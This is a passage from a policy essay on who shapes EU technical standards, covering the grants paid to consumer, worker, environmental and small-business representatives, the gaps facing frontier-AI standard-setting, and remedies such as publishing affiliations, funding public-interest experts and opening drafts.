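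At European level the EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing. The Commission gave the average yearly grants in its reply to the Ombudsman:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

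The total is about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind, from toys to AI. The largest grant goes to SBS, which represents small businesses, many of which the standards will bind. All four organisations follow JTC 21, but none has a vote. SBS leads the committee's working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. According to the Commission, ECOS seems mostly to observe.

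### How well the counterweights work

In the revision of ISO 12100, French labour officials won the argument over guards for belts and gears, but not the one over the flowchart.

The excavator standard is the safety organisations' best-documented failure. They had helped write the 2006 visibility test, including its gap, and the Commission objected only after a private citizen had petitioned the European Parliament. The safety organisations may simply have missed the gap or settled for what they could get, so the case doesn't prove capture. But it shows that well-intentioned people with good data can serve on a committee for years and leave a dangerous clause in place.

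According to the Commission's reply, its 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU money covers most of the funded organisations' costs and that they take part in more technical work than before. They still struggle with how long the work takes, the way standards bodies make decisions, and patchy representation in the national committees. The national committees matter most because they vote. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two people from civil society among the 89 members of the British committee for AI.

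Their presence can also make a committee look balanced without changing the text. It is hard to know which has happened unless somebody compares the drafts with the comments.

### Who could push back on frontier AI

Few of the machinery counterweights have an equivalent for frontier models.

| In machinery | For frontier models |
|---|---|
| Insurers that pay for injuries and run laboratories | None for large-scale harm; some insurers cover losses from cyber attacks |
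| Labour inspectors who visit factories | The AI Office, which can demand access to a model |
| Unions that know how people work with the machine | Unions for AI at work, but nobody in particular for the victims of an epidemic |
| Customers who want safe machines | Companies that build on models, which care more about errors in their own product than about harm to strangers |

The most serious gap is the lack of an insurer. An insurer has money at stake, keeps long records of past claims, and has reason to hire engineers as good as the manufacturer's. No institution pays out when a model helps somebody plan an attack, so none has built up such records.

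A few companies also hold most of the knowledge. Only they can study a model before release, with its safeguards off and all the internal test results at hand. When a provider's expert tells the working group that a proposed test is impossible, a consumer representative can hardly contradict the claim. Much of this advice would be honest and some of it correct, which makes dishonest or mistaken advice harder to spot.

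Government institutes are the best candidates to fill the gap. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who have broken the safeguards of every system they examined, so they could tell a committee from experience whether a test is feasible. The institute could send them through Britain's standards body, which still belongs to CEN and CENELEC. INESIA, a similar institute that France set up in 2025, could work through the French standards body, AFNOR. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but it is part of the Commission, which will later decide whether the finished standard is good enough. It therefore seems wise for the office's officials to remain observers.

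These institutes are less independent than an insurer in one respect, because they depend on government budgets. A government that wants AI companies to invest may prefer a mild standard. The British institute also gets early access to models mostly by agreement with the companies, and it might hesitate to put that access at risk.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the methods at least as well, but they too need a company's cooperation to see more than the public does. They would also have an interest in the outcome, because a clause that calls for an independent body to run every test creates work for independent bodies. They should declare that interest, as everyone else should, but it is a poor reason to leave them out. Staff also move between companies, institutes and evaluators, and people who share training and friends may unintentionally come to share assumptions.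 The committee would therefore need some members from outside the field, such as biosecurity officials and hospital security staff, who would ask why eight hours became two.

### Remedies

Publishing affiliations is the easiest remedy. Every expert would name an employer, and every consultant would name the client who pays for the work. The Commission could probably ask for this without new legislation. Its standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have enabled different groups to take part, and a request for general-purpose models could require that report to break down participation by employer and client. Experts might speak less freely if outsiders could read verbatim minutes, but this concern is much weaker for a published table of written comments and the group's reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

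Making the process public does not by itself change who takes part. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, keeps its drafts and mailing lists public, and most drafts state the authors' employers. Large companies still do much of the work, but anyone can check what they proposed.

Paid public-interest experts would do more for frontier AI, where too few people can contradict a provider on a technical point. The present grants are far too small to pay for enough of them. ETUC's whole yearly grant would cover perhaps three or four senior specialists at ordinary salaries, and AI companies pay much more. Private money fills some of the gap. The European AI & Society Fund, a foundation, pays for an ANEC task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries who are learning to work in the national committees. Such help is welcome but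 can stop at any time.

The German insurer is a better model because employers must fund it by law, so its income does not depend on pleasing any of them. Large online platforms must similarly pay a yearly fee for their own supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no such fee. A small levy on providers of models with systemic risk could pay for a dozen full-time experts. A public body would choose and employ them, and the providers would have no say in the choice.

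Experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in public, publishing successive versions between November 2024 and July 2025. The first draft would have required every provider to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, of March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested. Companies had lobbied for a shorter list. But there was also a legal argument for the change, since the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is common in much weaker systems.

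People still disagree about whether industry pressure or the legal argument caused the change, but they could see the change within days and argue about it while the text could still be revised. In a CEN working group, outsiders would have seen only the version that went to public enquiry.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs while other groups had only a supporting role in the process. This unequal access is a good reason to publish what was said in such meetings as well as the drafts.

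Publishing drafts is harder for CEN and CENELEC, because their members get part of their income from selling standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that someone would have to assess how openness would affect that business model. According to ETUC, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024 over its decision to release some of their standards. The Commission could pay for drafting the few standards that frontier models need and publish them in full, drafts included.

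The committee could not publish everything, because the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities have to stay secret. Whoever writes those tasks and sets their difficulty would have more influence than the committee over which models pass. The body that holds the tasks should therefore publish who its task writers are, who has employed them in the past few years, and how its test results change whenever it replaces a set of tasks.
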